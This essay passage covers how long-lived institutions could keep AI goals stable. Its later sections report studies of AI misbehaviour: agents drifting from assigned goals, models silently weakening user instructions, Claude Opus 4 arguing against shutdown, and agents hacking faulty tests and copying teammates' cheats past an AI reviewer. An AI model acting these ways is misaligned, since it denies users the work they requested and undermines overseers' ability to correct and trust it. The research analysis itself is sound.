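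Scholars have had less success with Meroitic, the language of a kingdom south of Egypt. By 1911 they had worked out how its letters sounded. But they had no long text in both Meroitic and a language they knew, and a century later they could read inscriptions aloud but understood only a small part of them.

### A warning for 10,000 years

In New Mexico, the American government buries waste from nuclear weapons in a layer of salt about 650 metres underground. Its rules required markers to warn people away, and set a period of 10,000 years, roughly twice the age of writing. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, asked 13 experts, in two teams, to design the markers. The experts included linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and materials scientists.

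*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes the designs and the experts' estimates of how well they would work. Sandia's instructions separated three questions: whether the markers would survive, whether people would interpret them correctly, and whether those people would then leave the waste alone. These correspond closely to whether the medium and symbols survive, whether the meaning survives, and whether the motivation survives.

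One team agreed on the following estimates for the end of the 10,000 years. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Technology at the time | Markers survive | Someone drilling for water then interprets them correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced than today's | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Similar to today's | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Less advanced | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The other team's six members gave separate estimates. For a less advanced society, all six thought the markers were more likely to survive than to be understood by the driller. The archaeologist Maureen Kaplan gave the markers an 85% chance of surviving and the driller a 1% chance of interpreting them correctly. These figures are informed guesses, and the six estimates of the driller's chances ranged from 1% to 50%.

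The experts did not estimate motivation. The study assumed that people who knew what was buried there would not dig, and Kaplan's team considered its job done once a reader understood the message.

Neither team relied on a single language. Kaplan's team explained that linguists cannot predict how languages will change, partly because events such as conquests change them. English, for example, is very different from its closest relative, Frisian, mainly because French speakers conquered England. The team expected that within centuries only specialists would be able to read any of today's languages, so it proposed carving the warning in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo. Future scholars could compare the versions, as Champollion did with the Rosetta Stone.

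The team trusted symbols even less. A skull and crossbones may suggest death to many people, but in Mexico bones can stand for the life force. An earlier group had proposed a hazard sign with an arrow pointing down, and some people who saw it took it as an instruction to dig. Scholars know that the beetle pictured in Egyptian tombs symbolised rebirth only because Egyptian texts explain it. The team made an exception for faces showing horror or sickness, since it believed people everywhere recognise these expressions. It also wanted huge, jagged banks of earth to make the place feel threatening. The other team relied less on such feelings and more on sequences of pictures.

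Combining languages, faces and earthworks follows the same logic as storing a file on machines of different designs. Readers would still need a reason to decipher the message. In Trauth and colleagues' report, the team argues that scholars translate Hittite because so few Hittite texts survive. The modern world will leave vast numbers of texts, so one more inscription might not interest anyone unless the monument around it was enormous.

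The stones would also have a blank space and a request that readers add the warning in a new language if the old ones became hard to read. This would let readers audit and repair the warning's meaning, but only if each translator understood the previous version and cared enough to carve another.

### A priesthood instead of a monument

Thomas Sebeok, a scholar of signs and symbols at Indiana University, had proposed giving people that job permanently. According to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025), the engineering company Bechtel commissioned Sebeok's 1984 report for the government's Office of Nuclear Waste Isolation. Under the plan, which Sebeok also sets out in *Pandora's Box*, the public would have a legend, retold every year in a ritual. Only an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, linguists, anthropologists and experts on radiation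 sickness would know the truth.

Sebeok told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the name was "merely a fancy term for a self-perpetuating committee", in which each generation would restate the warning for the next. This copes well with changes in language, because nobody has to translate anything much older than their own teachers. It also gives people a motive to stay away, since they will avoid a place they fear whether or not they understand radiation.

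However, the public's motive would rest on a falsehood. Sebeok compares the legend to laying a "false trail" in a passage quoted by The Atomic Priesthood Project, an art project. The Sandia experts insisted on telling the truth, partly because people who discovered that part of a message was false might stop believing the rest. A priesthood with secret knowledge might also use the taboo for its own purposes.

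Even honest priests would have to learn the warning from their predecessors, which would happen more than 300 times in 10,000 years, and learning passes on information less reliably than copying does.

### Why learning is not copying

A scribe can check a copy letter by letter against the text it was copied from, but a pupil has to infer a teacher's understanding from a limited number of examples. Suppose a teacher condemns interest on loans to a poor farmer, a widow and a sick labourer. These examples fit both "never charge interest" and "never charge interest to people in need". The pupil will probably choose whichever rule seems more natural, and then teach that one.

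Pupils who have the same idea of what is natural will tend to make the same mistake, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners, each learning from evidence produced by the one before. The learners start with a prior probability for each view, which is how plausible they consider it before seeing any evidence. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each learner then picks one view at random, in proportion to its updated probability, and uses it to produce evidence for the next learner. In the long run, the chance that a learner holds a given view equals that view's prior probability, whatever the first teacher held.

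For example, take a broad reading of the ban on interest, which forbids all of it, and a narrow one, which protects only people in need. Every learner starts with a belief of 0.8 in the narrow reading and 0.2 in the broad one. The teacher gives one signal, which indicates the teacher's own reading correctly 90% of the time. After a signal for the narrow reading, the learner's belief in it becomes

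$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.973.$$

After a signal for the broad reading, it becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.308.$$

A teacher who holds the narrow reading sends the right signal 90% of the time, so the pupil adopts that reading with probability $0.9 \times 0.973 + 0.1 \times 0.308 = 0.906$. If the teacher holds the broad reading, the pupil still adopts the narrow one with probability $0.1 \times 0.973 + 0.9 \times 0.308 = 0.374$. Repeating the calculation along the chain gives the following probabilities that a learner holds the narrow reading.

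| Learner | First teacher held the narrow reading | First teacher held the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90.6% | 37.4% |
| 2nd | 85.7% | 57.3% |
| 3rd | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| 5th | 80.9% | 76.6% |
| 10th | 80.0% | 79.9% |

The share of chains with the narrow reading settles at 80% because the changes in each direction then balance. Out of 1,000 chains, about 75 pupils of the 800 teachers with the narrow reading would switch to the broad one, and about 75 pupils of the 200 teachers with the broad reading would switch to the narrow one. Any single chain keeps moving between the two readings, so the broad reading can always return, but after ten learners its presence has almost nothing to do with what the first teacher believed.

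Better teaching slows this change but doesn't affect where it ends. If each teacher gave five independent signals instead of one, a pupil would keep their teacher's broad reading 97% of the time. The first teacher's influence would still halve about every 17 learners, and the split would still end at 80 to 20.

People seem to behave somewhat like these learners. In an experiment in Kalish (2007), volunteers learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's answers were used to teach the next person. As the theory predicted, the answers drifted from person to person towards the relationships that people find easiest to learn.

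### What would hold the meaning in place

The result assumes that all the learners have the same prior beliefs, learn in the same way, know how reliable the signals are, and each learn from only one predecessor. Griffiths and Kalish show that it also holds in a very large population where each learner has a randomly chosen teacher. The share of the population holding each reading then settles at that reading's prior probability. Mistakes must also be possible, because if every signal were unmistakable and correct, the first teacher's reading would last forever.

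The result is different if each learner adopts whichever reading is more likely. With one signal that is right 90% of the time, learners always believe the signal, so one pupil in ten gets the teacher's reading wrong, whichever reading the teacher holds. In the long run the two readings split 50 to 50, and the first teacher's view is still lost.

This rule can also exaggerate a bias. If half of all signals fit both readings equally well, 92% of learners end up with the narrow reading, more than its prior of 80%. With a prior of 95%, one signal is never enough to change a learner's mind, so everyone after the first teacher holds the narrow reading.

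A permanent original changes the result more than any of this. If every learner gets a signal directly from a founding text that has the broad meaning, 63% adopt the broad reading in every generation. With five independent passages to read, 97% do. Errors no longer accumulate, just as they don't when scribes all copy from one model, and this is a good reason to preserve a text exactly.

The text has to stay intelligible, though. As its language becomes less familiar, the words become weaker evidence of what the author meant, and once they are no better evidence than a coin toss, only 20% of readers adopt the broad meaning. If a key word changes its meaning, the passages that use it also stop being independent evidence. A reader who misunderstands "usury" will misunderstand it everywhere in the Bible, so looking up more verses won't help.

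### Asking a stored mind

In the model's terms, the stored mind that Finnveden and colleagues propose would let every generation learn directly from the founders and ask for as many signals as it needed, which no scripture has ever allowed.

The founders would first have to agree on whose mind to store. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both signed the United States Constitution in 1787 and wrote most of the best-known essays defending it. In 1791 Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison argued that it didn't. By 1816 Madison, then president, had accepted that long practice had settled the question, and he signed a law creating one. A copy of his mind from 1791 would presumably still have objected. An institution could avoid this problem by choosing one interpreter at the start, but the choice would settle questions that the founders had left open.

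A stored interpreter can also answer only questions put in terms it understands. Imagine that a church lawyer of 1179, stored intact, had to decide whether a modern savings account breaks the ban on interest. Somebody would first have to explain central banks, deposit insurance and steady inflation. That person could describe the interest as compensation for the falling value of money or as a payment for lending it. Both descriptions are accurate, but they could well lead to opposite rulings. Each new question could go to a fresh copy, so the effects of past briefings would not build up as they do in a chain of learners. But there would be more to explain every century, and whoever wrote the briefing would have more influence over the answer.

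People must also choose to ask for a ruling and then obey it. Medieval lenders had a very clear, authoritative ruling from the council of 1311–12, but people found exceptions because they wanted to lend at interest. A stored canon lawyer could have rejected each exception as it appeared, but that would have made no difference unless bankers and rulers had accepted the verdict.

Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the institution's other AI systems a motive to do whatever the interpreter would recommend. Unlike the bankers, these systems would then obey. They would also be responsible for noticing new problems, deciding which to refer to the interpreter and writing the briefings, so they would have to keep learning about a changing world while the interpreter stayed in storage.

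## Does an exact copy of an AI system keep the same goals?

An interpreter that stayed in storage would at least be easy to keep unchanged. Anyone with a model's weight file can use a checksum to confirm that a copy matches the original.

### Archived weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and stores the transcript with the weights. It records any preferences the model expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them.

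The promise still stood in late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page. However, the company does not usually keep old models running. Requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models available again at some point. It retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, about 13 months after releasing it. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made an exception to its usual shutdown for this model, partly because it was popular, and made no similar commitment for later ones.

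In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the promise makes the weights' survival depend on one company's survival, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company fails. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its record as an archive is very short.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Two machines with identical weights may respond differently to the same question. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks at random, favouring the more probable tokens, so the answer can change from one run to the next.

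Always picking the most probable token removes this randomness, but small arithmetic differences can still change the output. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and gets 1,000 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many circuits, and the order can depend on the chip and the software. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can determine which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

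Engineers can eliminate these differences. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, got 15 healthy machines to produce exactly the same results by fixing the order of instructions.

The prompt, the text that the model receives, has a much larger effect. Companies usually give an AI agent its task in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The weights contain the model's abilities and general dispositions, but the agent's task may exist only in the system prompt. An exact copy of a working agent therefore needs the weights, the system prompt, the surrounding software and the record of what the agent has done so far. If all of these are identical and the random choices are fixed too, the copy will do what the original does as long as both receive the same input, but copies working in different places will soon receive different input.

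### Faults during training

Error-correcting codes can protect a finished file of weights, but a computer must first calculate those weights through training. At each step, the computer shows the model some text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so a mistake can affect everything that follows.

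Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the error-correcting codes in a chip's memory don't detect mistakes the chip makes while calculating. If a chip multiplies two numbers wrongly without reporting an error, the memory stores the wrong answer. Google estimated that this kind of silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training a Llama model.

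Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent faults. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. The loss was almost identical within each pair, but the weights gradually diverged. One faulty machine matched its partner exactly for about 450 steps, then made an error, and its weights quickly diverged. The faulty machines made errors at very different rates, but the weights diverged at similar speeds on most of them. An error seems to push training onto a slightly different path, and ordinary training then moves the two models further apart.

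The loss can stay normal because it is an average over a lot of text, and many different sets of weights predict text about equally well. Someone monitoring only the loss would not notice that training had produced a different model.

Different weights don't necessarily mean different goals, and none of these studies measured goals. Ma and colleagues did compare answers after giving an existing model further training on multiple-choice questions. Where faults changed the result, they typically changed about 5% of the answers in a set of questions about everyday situations and about 38% in a set of mathematics problems, with little effect on accuracy. The faults generally changed no more answers than reordering the training examples on a healthy machine, which changed 7% and 57%. The exception was a faulty machine on which the loss jumped near the end of one run. The resulting model got every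 question wrong, so the problem would be easy to notice.

In studies from 2026, researchers simulated faults so they could control where and when the faults occurred. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during a small model's multiplications. In their main comparison, every run ended with weights that differed from the fault-free result, although the loss mostly stayed close to normal. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words a model attends to were among the hardest to see, because they barely disturbed the loss at first, yet they changed the final loss the most. Errors elsewhere in the model's forward calculation disturbed the loss more at first, but the effect faded as training went on.

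In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) did 7,664 training runs with simulated permanent faults, based on the detailed design of an Nvidia chip. Training withstood rare faults, but even at moderate rates, faults in certain circuits or number formats could make it fail completely.

Repeating calculations catches many of these errors. Altenbernd and colleagues found that redoing the latest training step after a warning sign largely prevented harm. Xia and colleagues' safeguards, which include doing the most vulnerable calculations twice, increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. A rich institution could run the entire training twice on separate machines, with the order of instructions fixed, and compare every bit. Silent corruption therefore looks like a manageable problem for the lock-in argument, and it can't alter weights that are already in an archive.

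### Keeping a goal under pressure

Goal drift is harder to prevent because it can happen even when every chip works perfectly. Arike and colleagues tested for it by having AI agents manage a simulated share portfolio for a fictional firm. In the system prompt, they gave each agent the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some shares served one goal and some the other, so an agent could not pursue both.

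Each step represented a quarter of a year. Over time, the agent received emails from dissatisfied clients and staff, news of rivals' success, and distracting technical questions. None of these messages told it to change its goal. If it started buying the wrong shares, it received favourable press coverage.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run in which nobody put the agent under pressure. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available money that the agent put into the right companies in the baseline, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure. Then

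$$\text{drift} = \phi_b - \phi_e,$$

or zero if the agent did better under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024) drifted to some extent. With a system prompt that simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The difference may reflect dispositions from training, but agents drifted away from both goals. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift in every case, without any change to the weights. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

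Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents drifted partly because they continued patterns in their own record. In another version of the test, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then return to its main one. The longer it spent on the temporary goal, the worse it did at returning to the main one. Sometimes it bought the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones.

Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and a measure that looks only at the agent's current holdings. If $R$ is the money in the right shares, $W$ the money in the wrong ones and $B$ the total budget,

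$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{R - W}{B}.$$

An agent scores 0 if its whole portfolio is in the right shares, 0.3 if 30% is in the wrong shares, and 1 if all of it is. Past mistakes don't count, so an agent can return to 0 by correcting its portfolio.

The newer models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers tested the last two with and without "thinking", an option that has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. Apart from small fluctuations, none of these models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

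### Taking over somebody else's record

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the portfolio for ten more quarters. The system prompt still stated the original goal, to maximise profit.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally continued the drift and made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a harder test, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

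It is debatable whether all of this is a change of goal. In the harder test, many models spent new money correctly but kept the old shares. A critic could call this careless portfolio management rather than drift. Unclear instructions did cause some of it: GPT-5-mini had trouble when the prompt didn't explicitly say that existing shares counted as part of the budget, but performed consistently when it did. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because their main prompt included this instruction and the same models had made a full correction in other tests. The distinction may not matter much to an institution, since its money stays in the wrong investments either way.

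There are other reasons for caution. Each model had only ten runs per test, and results varied a lot between runs. All the takeovers in the first test began from the same record. A similar simulation of a hospital emergency department suggested that the effect depends strongly on the setting.

Another experiment produced the opposite problem. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off consistently kept maximising profit. The record of past actions seems to have influenced them more than the written goal, as it did the models that inherited GPT-4o mini's drift. A long record can thus keep an agent doing what it has been doing, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour.

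Restoring an AI agent's archived weights may not restore its original goals. Suppose an institution discovers that its agent's goals have drifted, reloads the original weights and gives the fresh copy the files it needs to carry on. Even if every weight is correct, the copy can pick up the drift from those files. Starting without them would avoid this, but the copy would lose everything useful that the agent had recorded.

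### Copying by rewriting

An agent that works for years can't process its whole record at once, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Somebody or something has to summarise the record, and then summarise the summaries. The institution may also need to translate its founding text or reorganise its files. A computer can copy a document exactly, but a model that rewrites one generates it again token by token and can change it.

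In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested how well language models preserve documents while editing them, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including accounts, recipes, computer code and sheet music. Every editing task is paired with its reverse. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final file matches the original.

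The researchers put each document through ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, and scored how much of its content survived. The scoring ignored harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, but penalised a change to 800 g. These are the scores of the best three of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
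| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Most of the damage came from a few serious errors. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Giving GPT-5.4 tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered its final score slightly, to 68.3%, so the software around a model can affect its performance even when the weights are the same.

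The damage slowed over time. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing 3.2% in every round trip, it would have ended with $0.968^{10}$, or 72%, instead of 80.9%. This may be because the most fragile details disappear early, leaving a document that the model can reproduce more easily.

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* explained that the experiment was designed as a stress test with no human checks between steps, and that working systems can reduce the damage by checking their results. The 25% figure dates from the spring of 2026. Anthropic had released four newer Opus models by November 2026, so the figure may well be too high for the best current models.

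Related problems have appeared in later tests. *DocOps* (2026), a test of AI agents published in July, found that the agents often made edits that looked right locally but lost track of the document as a whole. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) examined apparently deliberate changes in 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 altered or weakened the instructions without flagging the change in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for 13 other models combined. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes, the Claude models acknowledged about three quarters of the time that they had substituted their own judgement.

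These were single requests, so the percentages don't show how errors build up and can't be compared with the DELEGATE-52 scores. They suggest that a more capable model doesn't necessarily copy more faithfully. A model that restated a regime's founding principles might soften those that conflict with its training.

### Texts that settle into a pattern

Researchers have also had models play the telephone game, in which each player passes on a message received from the last. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rewrites, starting from 20 texts written by people. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers scored the texts for rudeness, cheerfulness, difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line to each score:

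$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}.$$

Differences between the original texts survive if the slope $s$ is close to 1, but if it is close to 0, all the texts end up with nearly the same score. A text that starts with a score of $I/(1-s)$ keeps that score, which the researchers call an attractor. For example, suppose cheerfulness runs from −1 to 1, with $I = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.5, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.78. Both move towards the attractor at 0.75.

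The pull was stronger with more open-ended instructions, and stronger for rudeness than for length. As in the chains of Bayesian learners, a shared bias pushes errors in the same direction, so agreement among many copies of the same model would be weak evidence that they had preserved a text.

Facts can change too. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate texts from English into another language and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from the lorry on a bend and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus that had been fined in dollars. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion. In news stories, one model lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through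 French. Stricter instructions and less random word choice reduced the distortion but didn't stop it.

Both telephone-game studies used small or old models, and newer models would probably distort a simple news story much less. An institution could also avoid most of the problem by making every translation directly from the original, as scribes did with a master copy. This would be harder with an agent's working notes, which describe events that aren't in any original.

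### Copying, experience and retraining

An institution that wanted to preserve an AI system's goal for a very long time would duplicate the file of weights, have the system act and learn, and eventually train a successor. Only duplication resembles the codes and archives, because a machine can compare every bit of a copy with the original, and any difference is an error.

Acting and learning are supposed to change an AI system, so it can't be held to the standard of matching its original copy exactly. Because a checksum can't distinguish a useful change from a change of goal, the institution responsible for the system has to judge it by its behaviour or learn to interpret its weights.

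Training a successor is even less like copying. A new model may have a different design, in which case its weights can't be matched one by one with the old model's. Even with the same design and data, changing the order of the examples altered 57% of the answers in Ma and colleagues' mathematics test. Training the new model on the old one's output is also risky. Perez and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way sometimes lost rare kinds of content and collapsed towards the most common ones.

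Successor models also differ because their developers want them to. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down, especially when its replacement would not share its values. Fiora Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer Claude models object to retirement much less than older ones, and suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Some of the change may be intentional, since Anthropic said in 2025 that part of the remedy was to train models to view retirement more positively. The disposition weakened or disappeared within a few generations, even though the archived weights that contained it remained unchanged.

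### From thirty quarters to a million years

The stock-trading tests covered simulated time, so they can be roughly compared with the timescale in the lock-in argument. Ten runs of 30 quarters make 300 quarters, or 75 years. If a model shows no drift in any of them, and the risk is the same each quarter, the result rules out a quarterly risk much above 1% at the 95% confidence level. For even odds of lasting a million years without drift, the risk must be below about 0.7 in a million per year, or 1.7 in ten million per quarter. That is nearly 60,000 times lower than the tests can establish.

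More runs would narrow the gap. In theory, about 580,000 clean runs of 30 quarters would be enough, and a large company could perhaps afford them. But they would all test the first seven and a half years of one kind of work, and the risk may change over time. Testing many archives for a single year had the same problem. Arike and colleagues found that drift grew with the length of the record, and a real institution would meet situations that nobody had thought to simulate.

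Short tests are much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A test of ten quarters showed that a model can act against its goal even when its weights are intact and the goal is written correctly. This doesn't show that every future system would do the same. Nobody built these models to hold a goal for centuries, and the 2025 models resisted direct pressure that had swayed the 2024 models.

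## Could resets, checks and votes hold a learning system's goals in place?

Finnveden and colleagues propose procedures that would let the institution keep its goal even if some of its AI systems drifted, much as an archive keeps its data when individual disks fail.

### The proposals and their precedents

The simplest proposal is to reset a system often to a stored state that the institution has tested thoroughly. An AI that approves building permits, for example, could start afresh every morning, without anything it had learned from the previous day's applicants. This wouldn't suit an AI engineer that needed months of accumulated knowledge. For such a system, Finnveden and colleagues propose supervision by copies that have spent much less time on the subject and must approve every new design. These supervisors might not know whether each decision was the best one, but they could block catastrophic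 ones.

For hard questions, the institution would restart the original system from storage and ask it for a ruling. It could start several copies, brief each one differently, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. Finally, if drift is effectively random, many systems with slightly different backgrounds could judge the same question independently, and the institution would follow the majority.

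In MacAskill's version, published by Forethought, military and police robots obey a constitution and refer disputes to an AI whose goal is to enforce it. As other systems learn and their weights change, the institution reloads the original AI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. (Since those two disagreed about the national bank, the ghosts might need a tiebreaker.)

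Each proposal has a precedent among codes, archives and scriptures.

| Proposal | Precedent | What people or machines compare there |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a system, or consult the original | Scribes copying every Torah scroll from one model text | Letters |
| Supervise and retest experienced systems | Libraries auditing and repairing their copies of journals | Checksums |
| Take a majority vote | The repetition code, and the story of the three Temple scrolls | Bits or words |

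Supervisors have a harder job than scribes, because no checksum can distinguish useful learning from drift. To make it easier, Finnveden and colleagues suggest leaving the interpretation of the goal to one central interpreter. Supervisors would then check whether a system had roughly accurate beliefs about what the interpreter would want and was motivated to do it. A system that met an unfamiliar case would be motivated to ask. But a fault in the interpreter would affect everything, so they suggest using several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts.

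They also warn that resetting and testing minds in these ways would be a serious ethical problem if AI systems can be harmed.

### What five judges are worth

Suppose that five AI judges each give the wrong ruling 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same question, which has probability

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012,$$

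or about 0.1%. If all five always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the other four judges add nothing.

Real judges would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared flaw causes some of each judge's errors and makes all the judges wrong at once, while the remaining errors are independent.

| Share of each judge's errors due to the shared flaw | Wrong majority with 5 judges | Wrong majority with 101 judges |
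|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | effectively 0 |
| One fifth | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Extra judges remove the independent errors and leave the shared ones. This is the same limit that a common-cause failure sets on stored copies.

Identical copies of a model have the same weights, so they are likely to share many errors. If training left a blind spot, every copy has it. Copies can still differ because words are chosen partly at random and because each copy may have read different text since it started, and voting can remove errors that come from those differences. Shared flaws limit how much voting can achieve, but they don't refute Finnveden and colleagues, who propose voting only for drift that is effectively random.

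Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is

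$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

With nine judges and a measured correlation $\phi$ of 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. If copies of one model had a correlation of 0.9, a thousand of them would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the majority of annotators can be wrong about the correct answer, so these figures may not apply to clearer cases.

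The models in that panel are no longer the newest, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying design.

Voting failed even more clearly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If an archive's damaged copies can be identified, one good copy is enough, but here the votes did not show which model was right. When models erred, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

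An institution might treat disagreement among judges as a warning instead of relying on the majority. This works if some judges get the question right. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a check for contradictions misses errors that models share and hold consistently, because those errors produce no contradiction.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

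Judges that start out independent may not remain so if they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 AI agents, that tested whether agents would learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem.

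Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, and the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

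The agents' weights never changed, and the rule against cheating remained in their instructions. They may have inferred from the record that cheating was permitted, or simply learned from it how to cheat. Vaid did not test whether their goals had changed in any deeper sense. Adding more agents of this kind to a vote could make matters worse if they could see one another's work.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. These results suggest that an institution's supervisors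 can't rely on blocking a bad decision if other systems can still read it.

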